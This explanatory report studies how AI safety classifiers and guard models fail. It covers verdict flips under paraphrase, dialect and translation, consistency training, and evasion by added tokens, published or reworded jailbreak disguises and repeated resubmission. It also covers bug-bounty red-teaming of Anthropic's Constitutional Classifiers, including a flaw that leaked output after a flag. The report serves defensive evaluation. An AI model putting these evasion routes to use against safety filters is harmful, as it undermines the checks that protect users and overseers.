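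This portability reduces accuracy. When Bakker and Louizos predicted whether a guard model would call a response unsafe, the ROC-AUC on one dataset fell from 0.949 on the model used for training to 0.864 on a different model. On another dataset, it fell from 0.875 to 0.836. In some of their other tests, the transfer failed even though the new model's activations contained the information needed for the prediction.

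Operators can also cause the change themselves by fine-tuning a guard model for their own field. *When Safety Geometry Collapses* describes this in three guard models fine-tuned on entirely harmless data. One, Granite Guardian, went from refusing 85% of the time to never refusing, as its internal boundary between harmful and harmless texts disappeared. An operator who tested the tuned model only on harmless messages from the new field would not have noticed the failure.

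## Verdicts that change when only the wording does

A perfectly reproducible classifier can still give different verdicts on two sentences that mean the same thing. Reproducibility only guarantees the same score for the same text, and a reworded message is different text that may score differently. If the two scores fall on opposite sides of the threshold, the verdicts will conflict on every run.

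### Two refusals, two verdicts

*Guarding the Meaning* (Pinneri and Louizos, 2025) tested guard models that read a user's prompt and a response but have instructions to judge only the response. Its scores run from 0 for unsafe to 1 for safe, the reverse of the scores in earlier sections. One model gave the refusal "I am sorry, I cannot answer that" a score of 0.98 and the refusal "I cannot engage in unsafe conversations" a score of 0.41, so at a threshold of 0.5 it passed the first and flagged the second.

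The sentences differ slightly in meaning, since only the second implies that the request was unsafe. But both decline to answer, so neither is harmful and both should pass.

The apology may explain some of the gap. *Safer or Luckier?* (2025), a study of language models as safety judges, points out that chat models commonly apologize when they refuse unsafe requests, so apologies are associated with safe responses. Offers to help with something else are also associated with safe responses. Llama Guard 3 8B gave an average score of 0.999 to a refusal that mentions "harmful discussions" and then offers other help, so an alarming word alone doesn't cause a low score.

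An apology doesn't guarantee a high score either. Pinneri and Louizos wrote a set of refusals by hand and used Llama Guard 3 8B to score each one after many different prompts. Every refusal averaged at least 0.95. Yet for 12 of the 19 variants they list, including a plain apology, the score differed from the original refusal's by more than 0.9 after at least one prompt. The scores evidently depended on the prompt as well as the response, which the averages didn't show.

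### How often paraphrases flip a verdict

For a larger test, Pinneri and Louizos used prompts from ToxiGen, a machine-generated dataset for detecting implicit hate speech. They generated responses, and several paraphrases of each, with a small language model, Qwen 1.5 4B. They then used the same model to check whether each paraphrase kept the meaning, and discarded those that failed. Six open guard models scored the rest.

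The researchers measured the label flip rate:

label flip rate = originals with at least one paraphrase that gets the opposite verdict / all originals.

An original counts as flipped if any of its paraphrases changes the verdict, so the flip rate rises with the number of paraphrases. If each paraphrase had an independent 5% chance of changing the verdict, an original with ten paraphrases would have a 40% chance of counting as flipped. The consistency measure defined in the first section would still be 95%.

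The table gives the label flip rate by the score of the original.

| Guard model | Confidently unsafe (0–0.25) | Ambiguous (0.25–0.75) | Confidently safe (0.75–1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 50.0% | 83.3% | 0.25% |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 75.0% | 76.9% | 0.80% |
| Granite Guardian 3.1 8B | 60.0% | 23.6% | 0.06% |
| Granite Guardian 3.1 2B | 35.7% | 48.6% | 0.77% |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 38.9% | 50.0% | 0.58% |
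| ShieldGemma 2B | 53.1% | 51.4% | 0.49% |

Flips in the ambiguous band are unsurprising, because a small change in score can cross the threshold. Flips are more worrying when the classifier confidently flagged the original as unsafe, because rewording then lets flagged text through, even though nobody chose the paraphrases to deceive the classifier. Half of the responses that Llama Guard 3 8B confidently flagged had at least one paraphrase that it passed, but only one in 400 of those it confidently passed had a paraphrase that it flagged.

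The figures for the confidently unsafe band may rest on very few responses. The smallest group that can produce Granite Guardian 2B's figure of 35.71% is 14 original responses, five of which flipped. If the group was that small, the true rate could be anywhere from about 13% to 65%. By contrast, the larger Granite model must have rated more than 1,500 originals as confidently safe, because a smaller group could not produce its rate of 0.06%.

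### When the paraphrase changes the meaning

Some changed verdicts may be correct, because the paraphrase no longer means the same thing as the original. Pinneri and Louizos checked their filter on 1,379 sentence pairs that people had rated for similarity. At the working threshold, only 64% of the pairs it accepted were rated very similar. Their main text cites a precision above 90%, but the filter reached that only at stricter settings, one of which accepted just 24 pairs.

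The 64% probably understates how well the filter works on paraphrases, since three quarters of the benchmark pairs were not very similar. If 80% of the generated paraphrases keep the original meaning and the filter errs as often as it did on the benchmark, about 96% of the accepted paraphrases would keep the meaning. But with ten accepted paraphrases per original, more than a third of the originals would have at least one that changed the meaning, and one is enough to count as a flip. The filter may also do worse here than on the benchmark, because a model that misinterprets a sentence when rewriting it may misinterpret it again when checking the paraphrase.

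Some paraphrases that flip a verdict also change the meaning. In one published example, rewording "Don't let anyone in" as "Prevent any unauthorized access" raised Llama Guard 3 8B's score from 0.21 to 0.90. The new sentence allows authorised people in, so a different verdict may be right. Another paraphrase presented a call to exclude mentally disabled people from society as a measure for their own protection. The score rose from 0.26 to 0.87, although the text still recommended exclusion.

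The handwritten refusals don't have this problem because people checked their meaning. They confirm that wording alone can change a verdict, but not how often it does so for harmful text.

### Training for consistent scores

Pinneri and Louizos then trained the guard models to give all versions of a response a similar score. Their method is a form of consistency training and needs no human labels.

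The guard model first scores a set of paraphrases. Suppose the five scores are 0.20, 0.25, 0.30, 0.85 and 0.95. The software converts each score p into log-odds,

z = ln(p / (1 − p)),

which gives −1.39, −1.10, −0.85, 1.73 and 2.94. It then measures whether the values have a long tail on one side, using the quartiles Q₁ and Q₃, which cut off the lowest and highest quarter:

skew = (Q₁ + Q₃ − 2 × median) / (Q₃ − Q₁).

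Here the skew is (−1.10 + 1.73 + 1.69) / (1.73 + 1.10) = 0.82. The positive value means most versions have low scores and a few have much higher ones.

The skew determines the target p̂, the score that all versions should get. With a long tail towards "safe", the target is a low value such as the 25th percentile, in this case 0.25. With a long tail towards "unsafe", it is a high value such as the 75th percentile. If the scores are roughly symmetric, the target lies slightly below the middle, for example at the 40th percentile. Finally, training reduces the average distance from the target,

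loss = (|p₁ − p̂| + … + |pₙ − p̂|) / n,

which starts at 0.28 in the example. Only a small set of added weights changes, and the original model stays as it was.

This pulls outliers towards the larger cluster, even if the larger cluster is wrong. If the scores were 0.05, 0.15, 0.70, 0.75 and 0.80, the target would be 0.75. If the text was harmful, the model would learn to pass all five versions, including the two it used to flag. The loss doesn't use correct labels, so a model that scored every text at 0.9 would have a loss of zero.

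### Consistency bought with error

Pinneri and Louizos also tried the mean and the median of the scores as targets, and the choice mattered a great deal. The table compares flips among ambiguous originals with accuracy on BeaverTails, a set of responses with human safety labels. Each figure is an average over three models, and the changes in accuracy are relative to the untrained versions.

| Target | Flips, larger models | Flips, smaller models | Accuracy, larger models | Accuracy, smaller models |
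|---|---|---|---|---|
| No consistency training | 52.3% | 59.0% | – | – |
| Mean | 13.8% | 3.2% | −0.7% | −1.3% |
| Median | 30.6% | 12.0% | −0.6% | −1.5% |
| Skew-aware | 28.7% | 31.7% | +2.8% | +2.4% |

Training towards the mean produced the fewest flips but also reduced accuracy. According to Pinneri and Louizos, it consistently pushed scores towards "safe". For some models, no texts remained in the confidently unsafe band, so they couldn't calculate a flip rate for that band.

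In the example with five scores, the mean is 0.51. The model flagged three of the five versions, but training it towards the mean would make it pass all five. The verdicts would then agree, but if the text was harmful, they would all be wrong.

The losses in accuracy were small, and averages over three models are rough. Still, based on these averages, a developer who chose a guard model by flip rate alone would have picked one of the less accurate versions.

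### Gains and side effects

With the skew-aware target, the average flip rate fell by about 58%. Accuracy rose by an average of 1.6 percentage points, the relative gain of about 2.5% that Pinneri and Louizos report. The table shows each model before and after training, with calibration error in percentage points.

| Guard model | Flips, average of three bands | Flips, originals scored 0.5 or higher | Accuracy | Calibration error |
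|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 44.5% → 24.7% | 0.5% → 1.6% | 72.5% → 74.5% | 25.6 → 18.3 |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 50.9% → 18.2% | 1.3% → 2.9% | 68.7% → 72.0% | 28.3 → 18.5 |
| Granite Guardian 8B | 27.9% → 9.1% | 1.5% → 2.3% | 80.8% → 82.9% | 8.7 → 12.7 |
| Granite Guardian 2B | 28.4% → 15.2% | 4.3% → 3.6% | 79.9% → 79.8% | 4.7 → 8.9 |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 29.8% → 15.7% | 1.1% → 1.8% | 47.7% → 49.1% | 48.3 → 44.4 |
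| ShieldGemma 2B | 35.0% → 6.5% | 0.8% → 3.6% | 48.0% → 49.1% | 48.3 → 42.3 |

The average flip rate gives the three bands equal weight, even though the safe band probably holds far more originals than the others. Among originals that the models passed, flips became more common for five of the six. Suppose Llama Guard 3 8B passed 1,500 originals and flagged 40, both before and after training. Flips among the passed ones would rise from 8 to 24. Flips among the flagged ones would fall from 24 to 20, since their rate fell from 59% to 50%. The total would therefore rise from 32 to 44, while the reported average nearly halved. (That average is itself uncertain, because the three published rates for the trained model average 27.8%, not 24.7%.)

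The average flip rate can fall without any verdict changing. When Pinneri and Louizos applied temperature scaling to the original ShieldGemma 9B, its average flip rate dropped from 29.8% to 1.1%. They divided the log-odds by 5, which leaves every verdict at a threshold of 0.5 unchanged but moves every score between about 0.004 and 0.996 into the ambiguous band. Many stable texts probably joined the unstable ones there, lowering the average.

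Consistency training improved calibration for the Llama Guard and ShieldGemma models but worsened it for both Granite models, which were well calibrated at the start. The largest improvement in the published figures is about 35%, less than the "up to 40%" that Pinneri and Louizos claim. ShieldGemma's accuracy stayed below the 50% expected from random guessing, so its greater consistency is of little use on this kind of content.

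### Unfamiliar styles

Pinneri and Louizos checked whether the models had only learned to handle one kind of paraphrase by rewriting responses in four styles absent from training: Shakespearean English, legal jargon, melodrama and pirate talk. After training, all six models flipped their verdicts less often on responses they had confidently rated unsafe. On responses confidently rated safe, the flip rate rose for three models, from 6.5% to 10.0% for Llama Guard 3 8B, from 13.3% to 17.0% for the 1B version and from 18.9% to 26.9% for Granite Guardian 8B.

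Even before training, these styles caused far more flips than ordinary paraphrases. Granite Guardian 2B's flip rate among originals rated confidently safe was 49%, compared with 0.8% in the first test. A low flip rate therefore applies only to the kind of rewording tested. The unusual styles may also have changed the meaning more often.

Less exotic styles also affect verdicts. *Know Thy Judge* (2025) used a language model to rewrite responses in different styles, then tested four safety judges on them. Rewriting the responses as stories raised the miss rate by 24 percentage points for the HarmBench judge, 20 for ShieldGemma and 12 for WildGuard. For Llama Guard, it raised the false-alarm rate by 6 points instead. Bullet points slightly improved the accuracy of all four. Style made almost no difference to human judgments, which supports the assumption that the rewrites didn't change the correct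 labels.

### Dialects

Most people don't choose their dialect to suit a filter, so errors linked to dialect fall repeatedly on the same people. In *Not Safe for All*, Kim, Choi and Kim (2026) had a language model rewrite 4,616 image-generator prompts in five English dialects and ran several safety filters on them.

Dialect affected each filter differently. NSFW-T, an open classifier, flagged 15.6% of harmless prompts in standard American English, 32.4% in African American English and 43.8% in Chicano English, but only 8.0% in Jamaican English. OpenAI's moderation service rarely flagged harmless prompts in any dialect, but it caught fewer harmful ones in Jamaican English (25.4%) than in standard English (30.0%). LatentGuard caught more harmful prompts in African American English than in standard English (52.4% against 37.3%), but it flagged more harmless ones too (8.1% against 3.8%).

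Unfamiliar spelling alone doesn't explain this. Kim and colleagues added random typos to the standard prompts until the typos shifted a separate model's embeddings as far as each dialect had. NSFW-T's false-alarm rate then changed by at most 0.4 percentage points.

The cause may be the training data. When Kim and colleagues trained a classifier of the same design only on standard English, its false-alarm rates on dialects and on standard English differed by 11.5 points on average. When 1% of the training texts were in dialect, the gap was only 0.1 points. However, the same machine rewriting produced the dialect texts for both training and testing, so real speakers might benefit less.

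The largest effect is also uncertain because a machine rewrote the prompts and may have changed their meaning. The embeddings of the harmless Chicano English prompts had a cosine similarity of 0.61 to those of the originals, barely more than the 0.56 between different prompts of the same category. Kim and colleagues translated the dialect prompts back and found negligible differences in meaning, but no native speakers checked the dialect prompts.

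### Languages

Translation can also change the verdict while keeping the meaning. *HaloGuard 1.0* warns that strong results in English don't show that a guard model draws the line between harmful and harmless in the same place in other languages. Demirkiran and Ernstberger (2026), in *Language Is a Security Surface for Agent Guards*, tested this with 19 guards that decide whether an AI agent may take its next action. They translated the user's request, or reworded it in English, and left the agent's earlier steps and proposed action unchanged. The test covered 1,220 steps based on 58 requests.

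A placebo test changed only the spacing of the request, to measure how many verdicts flip because of noise or trivial changes in the input. For gpt-oss-120b, 12.7% of verdicts flipped in the placebo test, compared with 12.4–14.9% when the request was reworded. Without the placebo, nearly all of that instability would have been mistaken for sensitivity to wording.

English rewording raised the flip rate at most 1.4 percentage points above the placebo rate for any general-purpose model. This is much less than the flip rates of Pinneri and Louizos suggest, but Pinneri and Louizos counted originals with at least one flip, while Demirkiran and Ernstberger counted individual verdicts and changed only part of what the guards read. In about 60% of the steps, the agent's earlier text repeated most of the request's content, and Gemini 3.8 Flash gave identical verdicts when it didn't see the request.

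Translation had a larger effect. For the nine guards with fewer than 13 billion parameters, it raised the flip rate by an average of 1.5 points in French, 3.1 in Turkish and 4.4 in Amharic. Guards with 12 to 30 billion parameters mostly blocked harmless actions more often, while only guards below 10 billion missed significantly more harmful ones. The figures for Amharic and Swahili are less certain because nobody on the team could read those translations.

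Some of the changed verdicts were improvements. ShieldAgent, a guard built for agents, changed 12% of its verdicts when the request was in Swahili, but its false-alarm rate fell by 5.3 points and its detection rate hardly changed. The effect on a single request can also be much larger than the average. Another guard, TS-Guard, blocked 12% of the agent's steps when a request to recommend a hotel in Paris was in English, and 92% when it was in Turkish.

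## Inputs chosen to deceive the classifier

An attacker chooses inputs for their effect on the classifier's verdict, unlike the paraphrases, dialects and translations in the previous section, which were not chosen that way. Because the attacker needs only one version of a harmful request to pass, the minimum in the formula for adversarial robustness matters more here than the average error rate.

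Real guard models can have a low average miss rate even when every harmful request has a disguise that gets it through. *On Guardrail Models' Robustness to Mutations and Adversarial Attacks* (Bassani and Sanchez, 2025), a study from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, tested 100 harmful requests in each of 84 disguises that people had already published online. Llama Guard 3 8B missed only 10% of the combinations, but every request got through in at least one disguise. The same was true of Mistral 7B, a general model prompted as a classifier, which missed only 3%. Two disguises that always work, plus a few scattered misses, could account for both of Mistral's results.

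### Access and attempts

A threat model describes what an attacker can see and do. An attacker who has a classifier's weights can calculate how a change to the input would affect its score. They can also test candidate inputs on their own computer, unseen by the operator. Anyone who downloads an open-weight guard model has this access.

An attacker who sees only the scores has to query the live service, but can measure progress. If a change to a message lowers its score from 0.98 to 0.90, a classifier with a threshold of 0.5 still flags the message, but the attacker knows the change helped. An attacker who sees only verdicts gets the same result for both versions. Most chatbot users see only verdicts, and often they can't tell whether the classifier or the main model refused.

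A classifier that can be fooled by an attacker who sees only its verdicts can also be fooled by one who has its weights, but the reverse isn't necessarily true. A test result therefore means little unless the tester says how much access the attackers had.

The number of attempts matters too. If each attempt passes with probability p, independently of the others, at least one of n attempts passes with probability

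1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

| Chance of passing per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 40% | 99.4% | almost 100% |
| 1% | 9.6% | 63% | almost 100% |
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63% |

A classifier that misses 1% of harmful inputs protects fairly well against someone with ten attempts but hardly at all against someone with a thousand. This assumes that attempts are independent, which they rarely are. Attackers improve their chances by learning from failures, but the classifier also tends to block similar inputs together, so repeated variations on one attack are less likely to succeed than independent attempts would be.

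### One added token

The most effective attack in the Joint Research Centre study added tokens chosen with the help of each model's weights. Bassani and Sanchez tested 13 guard models and two set-ups of Mistral 7B on the 100 harmful requests, with 100 harmless ones as a control. On average, the models missed 7% of the harmful requests in their original form, 44.5% with one added token, 78% with two, and 96% with four.

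The table shows miss rates for six of the models. Its last column gives the false-alarm rate on harmless requests in the 84 published disguises.

| Guard model | Original request | One added token | Best of 84 disguises | False alarms in the disguises |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 1% | 54% | 100% | 8% |
| Llama Guard 2 | 8% | 97% | 100% | 4% |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 28% | 61% | 100% | 7% |
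| Granite Guardian 3.1 8B | 1% | 13% | 1% | 45% |
| Granite Guardian 3.1 2B | 1% | 8% | 1% | 85% |
| MD-Judge | 3% | 78% | 0% | 89% |

MD-Judge caught every disguised harmful request, but it also flagged 89% of the harmless requests in the same disguises. It seems to have reacted to the disguise more than to the request inside it. (Some disguises may be harmful in themselves, so not all of these flags are clear mistakes.)

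Some models had probably been trained on the published attacks. Bassani and Sanchez reworded a different disguise without changing its logic. Granite Guardian 3 2B had caught all 100 requests in all five original versions of this disguise, but 98 of them got past it in at least one of the five reworded versions. For Granite Guardian 3.1 8B, the number of requests that got past in at least one version rose from 2 to 52.

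These rates describe the classifier alone. The main model may still refuse a harmful prompt that passes. With only 100 requests, each rate is uncertain by up to about ten percentage points. Because the requests were plainly harmful, Bassani and Sanchez warn against taking the good results as evidence of general robustness.

### Public prompts and new ones

Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, tested whether guard models do worse on prompts that can't have been in their training data. Young ran ten models on 1,300 prompts from public datasets and 145 new ones. Qwen3Guard-8B had the highest accuracy on the public prompts, 91.0%, but only 33.8% on the new ones. Young reports a substantial drop for every model and suspects that the training data included public test prompts.

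For several models, the drop comes mostly from the mix of prompts. About 500 of the 1,300 public prompts were harmless, but only 10 of the 145 new ones were. A classifier that labels nearly everything harmless gets the harmless prompts right, so its accuracy falls on the new set even if it detects harm equally well in both. The last two columns of the table count only harmful prompts. These figures are calculated from Young's totals, and the ranges cover every possible result on the ten harmless new prompts.

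| Guard model | Accuracy, public | Accuracy, new | Harmful prompts detected, public | Harmful prompts detected, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 91.0% | 33.8% | 90–91% | 29–36% |
| WildGuard-7B | 87.1% | 41.5% | 83–85% | 37–44% |
| Granite Guardian 3.3 8B | 84.8% | 46.9% | 82–83% | 43–50% |
| ShieldGemma 2B | 66.2% | 27.6% | 47–49% | 22–30% |
| Nemotron Safety 8B | 64.8% | 24.1% | 48–49% | 19–26% |
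| Llama Guard 3 1B | 60.9% | 51.0% | 58–59% | 47–55% |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 57.5% | 29.7% | 32–34% | 24–32% |
| Granite Guardian 3.2 5B | 56.2% | 49.7% | 49–51% | 46–53% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 51.1% | 24.8% | 21–22% | 19–27% |

The accuracy of Llama Guard 3 8B halved, although it detected about the same share of harmful prompts in both sets. For the three strongest models, that share fell from 82–91% to 50% or less. The small sample can't explain so large a fall, since Young gives a margin of 8.2 points either way.

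However, the new prompts may simply have been harder. Young acknowledges a possible bias towards attack styles that seemed likely to succeed. The Joint Research Centre study provides clearer evidence that familiarity matters, because it reworded the disguise but kept the logic of the attack the same.

Young recommends judging guard models mainly by how well they generalise, and Granite Guardian 3.2 5B ranks first on that measure because its accuracy dropped least. But it detected only half of the harmful prompts in each set and judged 66% of the harmless ones correctly. Granite Guardian 3.3 8B's accuracy fell by 38 points, yet it detected about as many of the new harmful prompts and judged 88% of the harmless ones correctly. In 11.1% of cases, the 5B model also wrote a full reply to the prompt instead of a verdict, and Nemotron did so in 13.6%. Some of these replies contained the harmful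 material the model should have blocked, so operators should not show a guard model's raw output to users.

### Sending the same input again

An attacker can also resubmit an input that the classifier blocked. This doesn't help if the classifier always returns the same verdict for the same input. But if it passes a harmful input at random on 5% of runs, 100 independent attempts have a 99.4% chance of at least one success, and the first success takes 20 attempts on average.

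An attacker can resubmit a harmful input until a classifier with random outputs lets it through. *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators* (Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) calls this the "Nag Factor", after children who repeat a request until their parents give in. Suppose one classifier has an independent 5% chance of letting through each of 1,000 harmful inputs on every try, while another always lets through the same 50 and flags the rest. If each input is tried once, both let through 50 on average. After 100 tries of each input, the random classifier has let about 994 through at least once, and the fixed one still only 50.

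A fixed verdict helps the attacker in other ways. Those 50 inputs pass every time, for everyone who learns of them, without raising a flag that might alert the operator. Against the random classifier, an attacker raises an average of 19 flags for each success. A single query to a fixed classifier also shows whether a variant passes. With random verdicts, an attacker would have to try each of two variants roughly 430 times to tell reliably that one passes 5% of the time and the other 10%. But someone who already has a variant that passes 5% of the time may not care about the difference.

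A fixed verdict also protects less against repeated attempts than the example suggests, because it is fixed only for identical text. In the previous section's placebo test, a trivial change to the request flipped 12.7% of one guard's verdicts. Attackers who vary their input slightly can get something close to an independent verdict each time.

A classifier whose decisions are highly reproducible on ordinary traffic may be less reproducible under attack. Few ordinary messages score close enough to the threshold for rounding to change the decision, but an attacker who gradually lowers the score of a harmful message will at some point come close to it. Sending the same message again may then be enough to get it past the classifier.

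### Noise as a defence

Some researchers deliberately add randomness to classifiers, because a changing rule is harder for an attacker to plan around. *Using Randomness to Improve Robustness of Machine-Learning Models Against Evasion Attacks* (Yang, 2018) gives the example of a spammer who guesses which features a filter relies on and removes them from the email. Yang added randomness both when training a classifier and when using it. In experiments on spam filtering and intrusion detection, this made a random forest, which combines many decision trees, more robust to evasion.

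*A Dynamic-Adversarial Mining Approach to the Security of Machine Learning* (2018) uses randomness to defend against attackers who probe a classifier to map its behavior. Each answer they get depends partly on a random draw, which makes their map less accurate, especially where models trained on different features disagree.

The objection to using noise as a defence is that it can hide a weakness without removing it. Lucas and colleagues describe a defence for image classifiers that researchers first thought worked because it was random. Later attacks accounted for the randomness and defeated the defence.

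Lucas and colleagues tested how much randomness contributes to three random defences for image classifiers by fixing their seeds. Two, including randomised smoothing (covered in a later section), remained about as robust as before. The third adds noise to an image and then cleans it with a generative model. Its accuracy under attack fell from 88% to 67% with one fixed noise pattern. Alternating between two patterns raised it to 83%, and using three restored the original level.

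Lucas and colleagues conclude that most of the robustness comes from the cleaning rather than the noise. That seems right, but a loss of 21 points is still large, so an operator can't assume that a random defence will stay as robust when it is made repeatable. Rotating three patterns isn't a full solution, because an attacker who sends the same image three times can get different verdicts.

Randomness also makes testing harder, because an attack may fail either because the classifier is robust or because the noise disrupted the search. Lucas and colleagues therefore advise against randomness when the attacker may have the weights, though they cite earlier work in which it helped against attackers who could only send queries. Their experiments used images, but the chance of success over repeated attempts is calculated the same way for text.

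### Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic has paid people to attack its classifiers without access to their weights or scores. Its Constitutional Classifiers are designed to detect content that helps with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They are named after a "constitution", a written list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content that a language model uses to generate training examples.

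In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) looked for universal jailbreaks, which are single strategies that get detailed answers to nearly all the harmful questions in a field. They consider these the most dangerous jailbreaks because a layperson would need reliable answers to many questions to make a weapon.

About 183 active participants tried to get answers to ten questions, for rewards of up to $15,000. The researchers estimate the total effort at 4,720 hours, with a 90% interval from 3,242 to 7,417. Participants submitted 113 reports. None answered all ten questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model, though nine answered more than six at that level.

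One report's apparent complete success was due to a flaw in the surrounding software, which let users receive up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had flagged the response.

This prototype refused about 44% of the traffic on Anthropic's chat service, far too much for normal use. Sharma and colleagues then built a cheaper version for chemical weapons, which raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points and computing costs by 23.7%. On a set of generated attacks, the model refused over 95% with the classifiers and 14% without them. The thousands of hours of human attacks were on the prototype, not this version.

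In February 2025, a public demo let people try to jailbreak a system designed to block questions about chemical weapons. According to Anthropic's blog post *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), 339 people spent about 3,700 hours on it in more than 300,000 chats. Nobody got the system to answer all eight questions in the first five days. Four participants did in the last two days, one of them with a universal jailbreak.

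Anthropic did not change the classifiers during the week, so what participants learned on the first day still applied on the sixth. Participants also learned from an automatic grader whether an answer was detailed enough, which a real attacker would find hard to judge. In normal operation, Anthropic could have investigated the most persistent users and updated the classifiers.

### The 2026 successor

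Further attacks revealed that the first design had a gap, because it judged the response without the prompt. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, describe a successor that reads both together. A linear classifier on the main model's activations checks every conversation and sends about 5.5% of the traffic to a separate guard model. For these cases, the system combines the two results:

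z = 0.55 × z(activations) + 0.45 × z(guard model).

If the first score is 2 and the second is −1, the combined score z is 0.65. The combination works better than either part because their mistakes differ. On a set of about 7,000 earlier attack conversations, the two parts' scores were less correlated than those of two separate guard models. Cunningham and colleagues chose the best weights for each combination on the same conversations they used to measure success, which may slightly overstate the result. The activation classifier flagged more harmless scientific requests than the guard models did.

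They then paid people to attack four successive systems. In the table, a serious failure is a single attack that gets a system to answer more than five of eight questions in at least half the detail an unguarded model gives.

| System | Attempts | Serious failures | Failures per 1,000 attempts | Real traffic refused | Computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous generation | 695,000 | 13 | 0.019 | 0.073% | 100 |
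| Prompt and response together | 226,000 | 2 | 0.009 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Two guard models in sequence | 569,000 | 5 | 0.009 | 0.036% | 28 |
| Activations, then guard model | 198,000 | 1 | 0.005 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

The clearest improvement is that the final system needs less extra computation, about 1% according to Anthropic's summary, *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*. The summary also reports an 87% fall in refusals, but that is measured against the 2025 version's rate of 0.38%. The previous-generation system in the table already had a rate of 0.073%.

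The evidence for greater robustness is weaker. The final system had one serious failure in an estimated 1,736 hours of attacks, and it took 30 hours to find. At the previous generation's failure rate, 198,000 attempts would have produced 3.7 serious failures on average, with about a 12% chance of one or none. The systems also protected different Claude models, and the questions and rewards varied between rounds.

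Nobody found a universal jailbreak that got the final system to answer all eight questions. Participants in the reward programme also found none for the version with two guard models in sequence. But Cunningham and colleagues add in a footnote that experts outside the programme did find universal jailbreaks for that version, with considerable effort and automated tools. The programme's failure to find a universal jailbreak is therefore weak evidence that none exists.

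Evading the classifiers can also make the main model less useful to the attacker. When Cunningham and colleagues applied two kinds of disguise to difficult science questions, Claude Opus 4's accuracy fell from 74% to 49% with one and to 32% with the other. They find this difference worrying because it suggests that attackers could develop disguises that reduce accuracy less.

Anthropic states that no AI system on the market has perfectly robust defences, and it doesn't rely on the classifiers alone. A later description of its safeguards lists rewards for reporting a universal jailbreak and several prepared responses for when one appears. Quick repair matters because a jailbreak that beats a classifier keeps working until someone changes the classifier. Anthropic also checks users individually and lets some work without these classifiers. The outside firms it pays to watch forums and black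 markets therefore look for leaked credentials as well as jailbreaks.

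## Tests run before release

A developer tests a safety classifier by comparing its verdict on a text to a label, to another verdict on the same text, or to its verdict on a related text. The comparison determines which of the four properties the test measures. The strength of the evidence depends on the number of independent inputs, and often on a second classifier that grades the outputs.

### Repeats, labels and functions

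The simplest test sends the classifier the same text several times and compares the verdicts. It measures reproducibility and needs no labels. The repeats have to cover the range of server loads and hardware used in the live service.

A labelled benchmark contains texts that people have marked as harmful or harmless. The tester compares the classifier's verdict on each text with the label and calculates the miss rate and the false-alarm rate. Wrong labels limit how accurately the benchmark can measure these rates. If a benchmark has 1,000 harmful and 1,000 harmless texts, and the annotators marked 20 of the harmless ones as harmful, a perfect classifier would pass those 20 and appear to miss about 2% of harmful texts.

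A classifier can also have a good average score but fail completely on one kind of text. If 2% of the harmless texts quote hate speech to condemn it, flagging all of them raises the classifier's false-alarm rate by only two percentage points. Functional test suites reveal such failures by testing each ability separately, as software testers do with the functions of a program. Röttger and colleagues brought this method to hate speech detectors in 2021 with HateCheck, a suite of 29 tests. Each test consists of short labelled texts of one type, such as negated hateful statements or hate expressed without slurs.

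The tester reports a separate accuracy for each type of text. Many of the harmless texts closely resemble hateful ones, so a classifier that reacts only to keywords will fail some of the tests. Because the texts are short and simple, a failure reveals a clear weakness, but a pass is only weak evidence that the classifier handles longer, messier messages of the same type.

### Tests that need no labels

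Software testers often don't know what a program's correct output should be. They can still test a program that calculates sines, because sin(x) must equal sin(π − x) for every x. If the two outputs differ, at least one is wrong. Testers call this metamorphic testing.

One way to test a safety classifier is to alter a text without changing its meaning and check that the verdict stays the same. Wang and colleagues applied this method to content moderation in 2023 with a tool called MTTM, whose rules imitate how users alter toxic messages. The paraphrase, dialect and translation tests in an earlier section use the same method, and the label flip rate is one way to count the failures.

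Running a classifier on pairs of texts with the same meaning gives a minimum error count without needing labels. Both texts in a pair have the same correct label, so if their verdicts differ, exactly one is wrong. If 80 of 1,000 pairs get conflicting verdicts, at least 80 of the 2,000 verdicts are wrong, an error rate of at least 4%. The actual rate may be far higher, because the test doesn't detect pairs in which both verdicts are wrong.

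Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* describes related comparisons for its language models, though Anthropic doesn't call them metamorphic testing. Before a release, Anthropic gives Claude prompts with opposing political viewpoints and compares the responses. It also checks whether adding a person's gender, race or religion biases the answers on topics such as jobs and healthcare. A tester could use the same idea on a classifier by checking that a complaint about a noisy neighbour gets the same verdict whatever the neighbour's religion.

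People have to check a sample of the pairs for changes in meaning, as in the paraphrase tests described earlier. The tester should also rerun the unchanged texts to see how many conflicts noise alone causes.

### Attacks, fixed and adaptive

To measure adversarial robustness, a tester can collect harmful texts that earlier attackers disguised and count how many the classifier misses. The developer must not have trained on these attacks, so it is better to keep whole disguises out of training than to split the collection at random. If the collection contains 100 harmful requests in each of 20 disguises, a random split puts every disguise in both halves. The classifier can then learn to recognise the disguises in training and do well on the test half without being able to handle a new one. The test set also needs harmless texts in the same disguises, to expose classifiers that flag almost everything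 disguised, as MD-Judge did.

Red team members see the classifier's verdict on each attempt and use it to choose the next, whereas the inputs in a fixed test set don't change in response to the classifier. The red team is therefore searching for the worst case, which defines adversarial robustness. A successful attack proves that the classifier has a weakness, but failing to find one is only weak evidence of robustness.

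Some red teams come from outside the company. According to Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI*, two government bodies that test AI systems examined several versions of its Constitutional Classifiers before deployment. They found vulnerabilities both then and after deployment, which suggests that one round of testing before release isn't enough.

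| Test | What the tester compares | Reproducibility | Accuracy | Consistency under rewording | Adversarial robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identical repeats | Verdicts on the same text | Yes | No | No | No |
| Labelled benchmark | Verdict and label | No | Yes | No | No |
| Functional suite | Verdict and label, for each type of text | No | Yes, by type | No | No |
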